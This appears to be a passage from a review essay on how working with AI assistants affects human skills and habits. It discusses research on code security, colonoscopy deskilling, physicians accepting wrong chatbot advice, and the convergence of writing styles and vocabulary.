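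AI is not to blame for all of this neglect. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without Copilot, and none produced fully secure code either way. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated a password-storage study from before ChatGPT. In the original study, every student who wasn't told to think about security stored the passwords as plain text.

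In the new version, the researchers gave 80 freelancers different instructions and scored the security of their code from 0 to 7. Those told only to use AI averaged 0.3, and those given no special instructions averaged 1.3. When the task asked for secure storage, the averages were 3.3 with an instruction to use AI and 4.0 without one. So the main problem was that nobody had asked for security, which many developers knew how to provide when asked.

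An assistant can also produce good code that its user doesn't understand. Yardim and colleagues describe a student who copied a secure solution from ChatGPT. The code used "salting", which adds random data to each password before scrambling it, but the student was unfamiliar with the idea when interviewed afterwards. Another student received a secure solution, had trouble installing it and asked for something simpler. The student then used ChatGPT's replacement, which had no salt. A person who doesn't know what a salt is for can't tell that the second answer is less secure.

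None of these security studies used a removal test, so they don't show whether developers keep writing insecure code without the assistant. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) didn't use one either. It followed students through 2,636 programming sessions in which the AI's code sometimes contained bugs, including some the researchers had planted. Whether a particular coding fault carries over to unassisted work therefore remains untested. Researchers could test this with Naiakshina and colleagues' rigged assistant by asking its former users to store passwords again a week later, without the assistant, and counting how many chose MD5.

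There is some evidence that programmers' style is changing. *code_transformed* (2025) found that names in code on GitHub have shifted towards the forms language models tend to use, with fewer single-letter names, for example. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found less variety in naming among newer projects. Using "total_price" instead of "t" is more a norm than an error, and many programmers would call it an improvement. But AI may have written much of the new code, so these trends do not show that people have adopted its style themselves.

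### Whether developers still need these skills

One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked, "What's the point of learning all this", when AI can build the website. Programmers have stopped learning many things that their tools now do for them, and few people regret it. For a personal website, it may not matter whether the owner understands the code. Shen and Tamkin expect the details of syntax to matter less, which is partly why their quiz left them out.

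They answer that people who supervise AI need to be able to find its mistakes. The assisted developers fell furthest behind in debugging, which is central to that work. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) makes the same argument about training programmers, calling supervision without comprehension "vacuous". Liu and colleagues add that basic skills support harder ones. A calculator can do fractions, but a student who never masters them will struggle with algebra.

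The argument from supervision depends on how often AI is wrong and on who can catch the errors. If assistants become reliable enough, or can check one another, fewer people will need to debug by hand. In Bappy and colleagues' study, two engineers found unstated flaws. One of them asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a kind of attack he hadn't thought of. But he had to know that the question was worth asking. The other 12 engineers missed the flaws even though they were working professionals, so people with the skill to check code may not use it.

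## Doctors who work with AI

A doctor with decades of practice already has the skill that an AI assistant supplies, so the main danger is losing it. The best-known evidence of this deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists by how often they find any:

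adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies with at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies

Higher detection rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI detectors mark suspicious spots on the live video, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials they raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done with the detector off. Four Polish centres had installed one in late 2021 for a trial, and it switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived so that the endoscopists had time to get used to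 it. All 19 endoscopists were experts, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of 27.6 years' experience.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648, so if the two groups of patients were alike, they missed adenomas in about 39 patients that they would previously have found.

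Budzyń and colleagues also give the result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding an adenoma in the two periods:

odds before = 0.284 / 0.716 ≈ 0.40

odds after = 0.224 / 0.776 ≈ 0.29

odds ratio = 0.29 / 0.40 ≈ 0.73

After adjustment for the patient's age and sex, alarm symptoms and the individual endoscopist, the ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so differences in these factors don't explain the fall. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

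The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. But these growths are rare, and the confidence interval includes a fall of about half.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI was introduced. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that other factors may have influenced the result.

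One of them is a change in the centres' work. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second (648 without AI and 734 with it). Busier endoscopists may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on withdrawal times. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. In 37% of cases, the records didn't include the reason for the examination.

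The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason to suspect that the mix of patients changed. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. If only the detector had changed, and it worked as well as in the earlier trials, the rate should have been about 36.5%. Budzyń and colleagues think the endoscopists had got worse, which would mean that the AI made up for only part of the loss. But a group of patients with fewer adenomas would also have lowered the rates both with and without AI, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

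Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, which complicated the Alibaba results too. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it started highest (39.7%) and by 8.4 at the next highest (29.4%). The paper's totals imply that it fell by only about 1 and 4 points at the other two. Without the first centre, the overall fall would be about 4.5 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. This shows how much the finding depends on one clinic, although dropping the most extreme centre after seeing the results is not a fair test.

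The change was also surprisingly fast. The 19 endoscopists had done an average of perhaps 40 to 60 colonoscopies with the AI, after careers of thousands without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experts' skills are unlikely to drift much in a few months, so time alone probably doesn't explain the fall. But if skills drift that slowly, it is also hard to believe that these experts forgot how to see a fifth of the adenomas they used to find.

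The journal later published several letters about the study. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but reject the conclusion that doctors should retreat from AI. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and write that better studies must still determine whether the effect is real.

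### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

A larger trial has since failed to find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies behind them, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

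The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more. This measure doesn't need a laboratory report, because the endoscopist judges the size by eye, but it is less well validated than the adenoma detection rate.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
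| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The AI helped only the less experienced group, and neither group differed significantly from its starting level after the AI was removed. Both confidence intervals exclude a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but include smaller losses.

The 36.3% in the bottom row mostly reflects who was still taking part rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after the AI was removed, while those who did the most had higher rates from the start. The odds ratio is close to 1 because it takes account of who did each examination.

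Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. For the less experienced endoscopists, the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and ordinary practice might have improved their skills over that time. If it did, the improvement could have offset a small loss from using AI and produced the flat result.

The two studies may be compatible. In Norway the AI was permanently removed for the last phase, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is removed. The studies also counted different things, so if the Polish endoscopists mainly overlooked tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure, which starts at 5 millimetres, would not pick up the change.

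Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not fall, while the strongest among them improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for people to improve for other reasons. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence on clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

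### Skill, attention and blind spots

Detection may fall because endoscopists search less carefully, rather than because they have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when an AI detector was running, and another in which physicians reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. Endoscopists used to waiting for a marker on the screen might keep searching less when the AI is off. This would explain how experts could get worse within three months, and why they might recover once the AI was permanently removed.

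Van de Sande and colleagues propose a less worrying account, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to others. An endoscopist who trusts the detector to spot growths might concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, including places the camera easily misses. They think this is dangerous only if hospitals let people lose the skills they need when the AI is off or wrong. Their account is plausible, but if it is right, the Polish endoscopists should have improved at something else, and the data include no measure of how well they exposed the bowel.

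None of these accounts involves doctors picking up the AI's own errors. An endoscopist who had picked up the detector's errors would miss the same kinds of growth it misses and find the rest as well as before. Budzyń and colleagues did not test for this, which would require knowing which growths the AI misses and checking whether its users miss them too.

They also left out sessile serrated lesions, the growths that endoscopists would be most likely to learn to overlook. These lesions look quite different from ordinary adenomas, and the standard detection rate excludes them. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that AI has helped less with serrated lesions than with adenomas. They fear that endoscopists who look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps will miss whatever it fails to mark. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be greater for these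 lesions, and want clinical trials to test this.

### A clinician who learned to predict a model

A case much closer to learning from an AI's judgements is that of Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. She sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a condition caused by a blockage in the urinary tract. She examines their kidneys by ultrasound, and some go on to a more invasive nuclear scan. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted from the ultrasound how serious each case was. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she gradually found that she could tell how the model would classify an image.

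The model was then in a silent trial, in which researchers run a system on real patients without letting its predictions guide care. Even so, the share of children Rickard sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. Jethro Kwong and colleagues, who published the case in 2024, called the change "induced belief revision". They say it can happen when a clinician absorbs a pattern, either while collecting and labelling data for a model or by repeatedly seeing the model's inputs and outputs.

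Vicente and Matute describe this as a change in a group of clinicians, but the hospital's account is only about Rickard. With one person and no comparison, it is hard to know how much the model contributed. Three years of experience could have made her more selective anyway, although the hospital reports no other changes to her practice. She had also worked with the model far more closely than an ordinary user does.

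The hospital considers the change good for patients because fewer children had an invasive scan. That judgement depends on whether any child who needed a scan went without one, which the hospital does not address. It also depends on what the model had learned. *The silent trial* explains that the developers counted a case as obstructive if the child eventually had an operation to relieve the obstruction. Someone who learns the model's criterion therefore also learns past surgeons' views of when to operate, and those views are partly norms.

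The case also matters for research. During the model's first silent trial in 2020, a separate team recorded the predictions and kept them from the clinicians to avoid influencing their decisions. If clinicians can pick up a model's criterion before anyone uses the model in care, the "unassisted" group in a later trial may already have learned from it, in which case the trial will understate the model's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues raise the opposite problem with colonoscopy trials. If working with AI makes endoscopists less careful on days without it, the trials compare AI with a weakened version of ordinary care and exaggerate AI's benefit.

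### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors are unlikely to learn errors from an AI unless they first accept them, and randomized trials show that many do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on one such trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

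The physicians with sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. This average covers all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss where the advice was wrong must have been twice as large:

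loss per flawed case = 14.0 × 6/3 = 28 points

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse physicians did with bad advice than they would have done unaided. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 study in which systematically biased imaging models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points.

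How often doctors follow bad advice from an AI seems to vary with how the AI presents it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. The advice came from GPT-4, and the researchers left its mistakes uncorrected. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the model's wrong answer in 25% to 31% of the cases where it erred, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30%. Among those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, the figure was between 63% and 80%. Many in this last group apparently settled on the first item, although doctors use such lists to avoid choosing one answer too early.

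These percentages rest on few cases. The model was wrong on five of the 20 cases when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list and four when it reasoned step by step, so the groups saw partly different mistakes. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without AI. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12.2 points above those without AI. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, this advantage was no longer significant.

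### Experience as a protection

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, and people defer to the AI more when an answer is hard to check.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, reports how often clinicians with different levels of experience adopted an AI's diagnosis. Clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. When the two differed, professors switched to the AI's answer least often, 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The AI was an image classifier, and the study was not randomized.

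It was sensible for junior residents to defer to the AI. Across all groups, clinicians who switched to the AI's answer were correct 96% of the time. When professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was correct in 11 of 26 cases. The paper's figures imply that when junior residents did so, they were correct in only 8 of 48. Telling junior residents to trust the AI less would probably have made their diagnoses less accurate, unless they also learned to recognise when it was wrong.

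Clinicians working with the AI corrected 384 mistaken diagnoses and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's original diagnosis had agreed with the AI's, so the clinician was not adopting a mistake made by the AI.

A doctor's opinion of AI is also a poor guide to how the doctor will use it. Vinas and colleagues gave physicians an AI's false classification of patients. Physicians who thought well of AI, or rated this system as reliable, did not follow it significantly more in their treatment decisions. Vinas and colleagues defend the physicians on the grounds that doctors learn to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and that the disease was invented, so they had no knowledge of their own with which to question the classification. This makes it reasonable to treat the patients as the AI advised, but it is a weaker excuse for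 the physicians' final judgements of the drug, because by then they had seen how all 60 patients fared.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling in trainees

Medical educators use three terms for harm to skills, and researchers need a different comparison to detect each one. To detect deskilling, they compare people with their own earlier performance. To detect never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill, they have to compare trainees with peers who trained without AI. To detect mis-skilling, in which a trainee learns wrong behaviour, they have to compare the trainee's errors with the AI's.

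The best evidence on deskilling among people still learning comes from the seven less experienced Norwegian endoscopists. Their skills did not measurably decline, but the group was too small to rule out a modest loss.

These doctors' results are much less informative about never-skilling, because all of the doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study and so had learned the basics without the study's AI. They probably still had more to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study estimating that trainees need 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. Pedersen's team had expected the gain from the AI to persist after its removal, but it did not. The AI evidently helped these doctors find polyps without teaching them to find more on their own. Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainees who start with AI may never develop the way of searching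 that marks the best endoscopists. Testing this would require comparing trainees who had AI from their first colonoscopy with trainees who did not.

Good results with AI can easily hide never-skilling. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial from March 2026, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model named the right disease 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. A teacher who saw only the assisted answers would have concluded that most of the class could recognise this disease. The trial did not test whether the students who used the model could later recognise it on their own.

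The most direct evidence on mis-skilling is still the invented tissue task, in which people who had used a faulty assistant often kept making its mistake after it was gone. The trials of wrong advice from language models ended with the advice still available, so they could not show whether the errors would persist without it. Rickard's case shows a clinician absorbing a model's criterion, but her hospital considers that criterion sound. A trainee may well absorb one in the same way from a model that is wrong about some patients. Teachers would have difficulty noticing, since the trainee's answers would agree with the software's.

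## Indian and American writers given the same suggestions

A writing style has no right answer the way a diagnosis does, so people who adopt an assistant's style may never see a case that gives them reason to drop it. The assistant's influence is easiest to see among people who would otherwise write differently. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave the same assistant to writers in India and the United States in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*.

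### Food, festivals and a request for leave

The 60 Indian and 58 American participants had all lived in their own country since birth. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Random assignment gave 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans an AI assistant, an autocomplete tool that ran on GPT-4o. When the writer paused for a tenth of a second, the tool suggested up to ten more words in grey, which the writer could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on.

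The writers saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 12.3% of them. In the average task, Indians accepted 25% and Americans 19%. These averages are higher than the overall rate because they give every task equal weight, and writers who saw fewer suggestions in a task tended to accept a larger share of them. Accepting a suggestion adds several words with one keystroke, so even a low acceptance rate can produce a lot of text. The assistant's words made up 53% of the Indians' finished texts and 42% of the Americans'.

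Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians edited accepted suggestions in 63.5% of their tasks and Americans in 59.4%, and take this as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. That claim is weak because they compared 100 random resamples of the data for each country, and with enough resamples almost any gap will look significant. The spread of the resamples implies a standard error of about six points, which is larger than the gap.

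To measure how alike the texts were, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers computed by a language model. Texts with similar content and style get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, A and B, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common.

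The assistant raised the average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54 (d = 0.44). It also made texts from the same country more alike. To see which group had moved toward the other's style, Agarwal and colleagues compared the assisted writers of each country with the unassisted writers of the other. The assistant moved Indians' writing toward the Americans' natural style (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing toward the Indians' (d = 0.12). Part of this difference may reflect the Indians' heavier use of the suggestions, which the researchers regard as a finding in its own right.

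They also trained a program to guess a writer's country from the embedding. It was right for 90.6% of unassisted texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the leave requests, which mention no foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without assistance to 60% with it. Always answering "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted requests, which suggests that they kept little trace of nationality, although the test used only 65 emails.

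The assistant had less effect on what people chose to write about. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but only 5 of the 36 Indians with the assistant wrote about Christmas, nearly the same share as the 3 of 24 without it. Three Indians with the assistant named sushi as their favourite food and none of those without it did, a difference that could be due to chance.

Descriptions seem to have changed more. One unassisted writer described Diwali as four days of sweets and firecrackers, with earthen lamps around the house and family worship of the goddess Laxmi. An assisted writer also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but left out the goddess and called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Much of that text could also describe Christmas. Different people wrote the two texts, and the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they show what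 kind of detail can disappear but not how often it does.

Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence. The assistant reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries, as measured by a grammar checker. If correction alone had caused the convergence, it should have changed the Indians' texts more.

### Emails to a supervisor

A newcomer to a job has to learn how people there ask for things, disagree and say no. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested how AI drafts affect this in 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees. Each employee wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language, one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first without AI. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a complete AI draft, which they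 could edit or discard. The draft was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other.

The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and other signs of an indirect style per 100 words. Writing alone, the Japanese used more of them than the Americans. Given the direct draft, the Japanese used 3.70 fewer than before and the Americans 0.53 fewer. Given the apologetic draft, the Americans used 4.90 more and the Japanese 0.23 more. One American writing alone told the boss, "we need to stick to our basics and revert changes". Another, given the apologetic draft, sent an email that included "I apologize for the inconvenience during your busy schedule".

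Both groups edited lightly. Words from the draft made up 87% to 90% of the Japanese emails and about 94% of the American ones.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have the most influence when they clash with the writer's own culture. Copying alone would produce the same pattern. If r is the share of the email that comes from the draft, then roughly:

change in style = r × (draft's score − writer's own score)

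When a draft is close to a writer's own style, even copying all of it will hardly change their writing. The larger shifts toward an unfamiliar style therefore don't show that people are more open to it. If anything, the Japanese participants resisted it slightly, since they kept less of the direct draft than of the apologetic one.

The drafts also reduced differences between individuals. In the researchers' statistical model, the change in markers from a person's unaided email to the one written with a draft was 0.93 lower for each extra marker in the unaided email. Two people who differed by one marker when they wrote alone would therefore differ by only 0.07 with a draft. Some of this reduction is probably regression to the mean, since each person wrote only one unaided email.

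The experiment probably exaggerates the effect an ordinary assistant would have on writers. Sakai and colleagues chose drafts with a strong contrast in style. The models they tried wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee would normally receive something closer to local custom than the direct draft. The analysis also leaves out people who didn't ask for both drafts, who made up 36% of the Americans and 3% of the Japanese. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to write what they really felt. Nobody sent the emails, so writers faced no consequences for misjudging the tone.

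### Different kinds of variety

A text can use a wide range of words and still resemble other people's texts. Agarwal and colleagues measured vocabulary range with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The assistant raised this ratio among Indians to the American level, but it also made their texts harder to tell from American ones. Studies of homogenization can therefore seem to contradict each other when they measure different things.

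| What is compared | Common measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole texts by different people | Average cosine similarity of their embeddings | Whether content or style has changed |
| Words within one text | Type-token ratio, or how far a text runs before its vocabulary repeats | Whether writers resemble one another |
| Phrases in different texts | Share of four-word sequences found in more than one text | The same idea in different words |
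| Ideas from different people | Average similarity of the ideas | Whether the shared ideas are good |

The best-known early result on variety across writers comes from Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), readers found individual stories more creative when the writers had story ideas from an AI, but different people's stories became more alike. A writer who looks only at their own story sees the improvement, but would have to read the other stories to notice the loss of variety.

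Li and colleagues found the same trade-off in stories that were planned, written, reviewed and revised in separate steps. Stories produced entirely by AI were more creative but less varied than those produced entirely by people. When a person did only the planning, the stories were more varied than the all-AI ones and just as creative. When a person did only the revising, the stories were also more varied but less creative.

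Participants in such experiments may have little reason to be original. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) therefore offered bonuses for either originality or technical quality. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of them could use a GPT-5 Mini chatbot however they liked.

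The assisted texts were significantly more alike than the unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons that used embeddings. The AI's first drafts had been much more alike, sharing whole openings such as a narrator who wakes up somewhere, but people edited out much of the similarity. In the stories, they mostly changed the wording. The final assisted stories shared no more phrases than unassisted ones, but were still closer in content and style, as measured by embeddings.

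A bonus for originality made the assisted pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures, but they were still less varied than pitches by people who worked alone. The bonus made no significant difference to how varied the stories were. Participants with more experience with AI relied on it more and wrote more similarly to each other.

The Indian–American comparison has the same statistical weakness as the tissue study of medical students, because each text appears in many pairs. Agarwal and colleagues treated 6,960 pairs as independent observations, although only 118 people had written the texts. This does not invalidate their estimate of the increase in similarity, but the estimate is much less certain than their significance test implies. Jo and Raghavan avoided this problem by recalculating their results with each participant left out in turn.

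### Published writing

Outside experiments, the evidence for homogenization is mixed. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, going back to 1982. Vocabulary within each paper was more varied from 2024 onwards, when authors could first have made wide use of AI tools, than in the three years before. Texts ran 19% longer before their words started to repeat.

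Kosch and colleagues count this finding as evidence against the claim that AI makes writing uniform. But it concerns variety within each paper, which rose in the Indian essays even as the writers grew more alike. Kosch and colleagues also measured the phrases that papers share, which tests the claim more directly. In each year from 2009 to 2020, between 0.37% and 0.41% of four-word sequences appeared in more than one of that year's sampled papers. The figure rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small and began before the tools arrived, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

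Individual writers may also react in different ways. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025; a different Doshi from the one who studied stories) followed 2,100 people who posted on the chat platform Discord before and after ChatGPT's release. They scored each person's writing by how much better a recent language model predicted it than a model trained only on older text did. By this measure, 18% of people moved towards an AI-like style and 21% moved away from it. Another 41% wrote more about AI but kept a fairly steady style, and the rest fitted none of these groups. The average score had risen 23% by mid-2023 and later fell 18% from its peak. Doshi and Li suggest that people began to avoid a style that had gained a bad reputation, but their data don't show anyone's motives or who was using AI.

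### After the assistant is gone

The assistant was still available when the experiments with Indian and American writers and with email drafts ended, and Sakai and colleagues say lasting effects remain unknown. At Alibaba, agents' wording changed only in the part of the chat where the assistant helped them.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT's effects on people's ideas last after they stop using it. For five days, 31 students used ChatGPT to think of new uses for everyday objects and new features for products, while 30 others worked alone. The ChatGPT users' ideas were more creative during those days, but most of that advantage had gone on the seventh day, when everyone worked without ChatGPT. Their ideas stayed more alike, however. A month after the experiment, the average similarity was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 among the others, though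 the groups had started almost equal (0.35 and 0.36).

If that result is right, the students lost the benefit of using ChatGPT, but their work remained similar to one another's. However, the result comes from only 61 people, and the last test was a follow-up survey outside the week of laboratory sessions, which makes it harder to rule out ChatGPT use. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether former users were still ahead on novelty after a month.

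*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment on single words, in which 496 native English speakers played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For several pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", the chatbot used one word with some players and the other with the rest. The players also described pictures aloud. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present.

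During the game, players used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% if the chatbot had used its synonym. Afterwards, the figures were 58% and 23%. The effect therefore shrank only a little:

gap during the game = 61 − 17 = 44 points

gap afterwards = 58 − 23 = 35 points

share remaining = 35 / 44 ≈ 80%

The gap is between people who were pushed in opposite directions, so the change from anyone's normal habit was smaller than the gap. Only 15 of the 496 players noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words, which suggests the players weren't copying it on purpose.

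This is good evidence that people can carry an AI's wording into their own speech, at least for a few minutes. The words were neutral, so nobody had a reason to prefer "cup" to "mug". Yakura and colleagues point out that people influence each other's words to a similar degree in conversation. A talkative colleague might therefore have much the same effect as a chatbot, but on far fewer people.

### "Delve" in print and in speech

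Some words became much more common in published writing after ChatGPT's release because the model used them often. In the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied, "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022 and 0.64 times in 2024. As with the names in code on GitHub, AI may have written much of this text itself. Few authors acknowledge using AI, so disclosures can't show how much of the text it wrote.

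Unscripted speech offers a better test, because people rarely use a chatbot to choose their words in conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. On average, 20 words that language models overuse became about 23% more frequent, while their synonyms rose by only about 3%, which could be chance. "Surpass" more than doubled in frequency, but "delve" did not rise significantly, and "realm", another word ChatGPT supposedly overuses, became rarer.

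Anderson and colleagues are cautious about what caused the rise. Many of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT, so the models may have learned an existing trend and reinforced it. "Align" may have risen because guests were discussing how to align AI with human values. The mix of speakers also changed. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so the habits of its host and guests could explain part of the rise.

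Yakura and colleagues had far more data, 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted speech. To separate ChatGPT's influence from ordinary language change, they estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT. They based each estimate on a combination of words that ChatGPT didn't favour but whose popularity had followed the same course before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the estimate after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. They found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of the release date.

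The timing makes ordinary language change an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. But the speakers may not have learned the words directly from a chatbot. They could have picked them up from articles or other people, and some may have prepared with AI-written notes. The experiment with synonyms partly addresses this by showing that direct contact with a chatbot is enough for people to pick up its words.

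From mid-2024, "delve" became less common on podcasts and eventually fell below the estimate, and by 2026 it was back to 0.06 per 10,000 words in the conference papers. By then people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI, and newer versions of ChatGPT used it less, so its use could have fallen because people avoided it or because they saw it less often. Among less notorious words, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common in speech, and "underscore" kept rising in the conference papers. People seem able to drop an AI's habits once they notice them, but hardly anyone noticed them in the picture game.

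### The case for a shared style

Every profession teaches newcomers to write in a certain way, and for good reason. Colleagues read a report faster when it follows a familiar pattern, and a new employee who doesn't know how to ask for leave is better off sending a conventional request than an accidentally rude one. People working in a second language may gain the most. Yakura and colleagues note that language models make it easier for non-native speakers to communicate in formal English. Indian writers took about three minutes on average to finish a text with the autocomplete tool, compared with more than four and a half without it.

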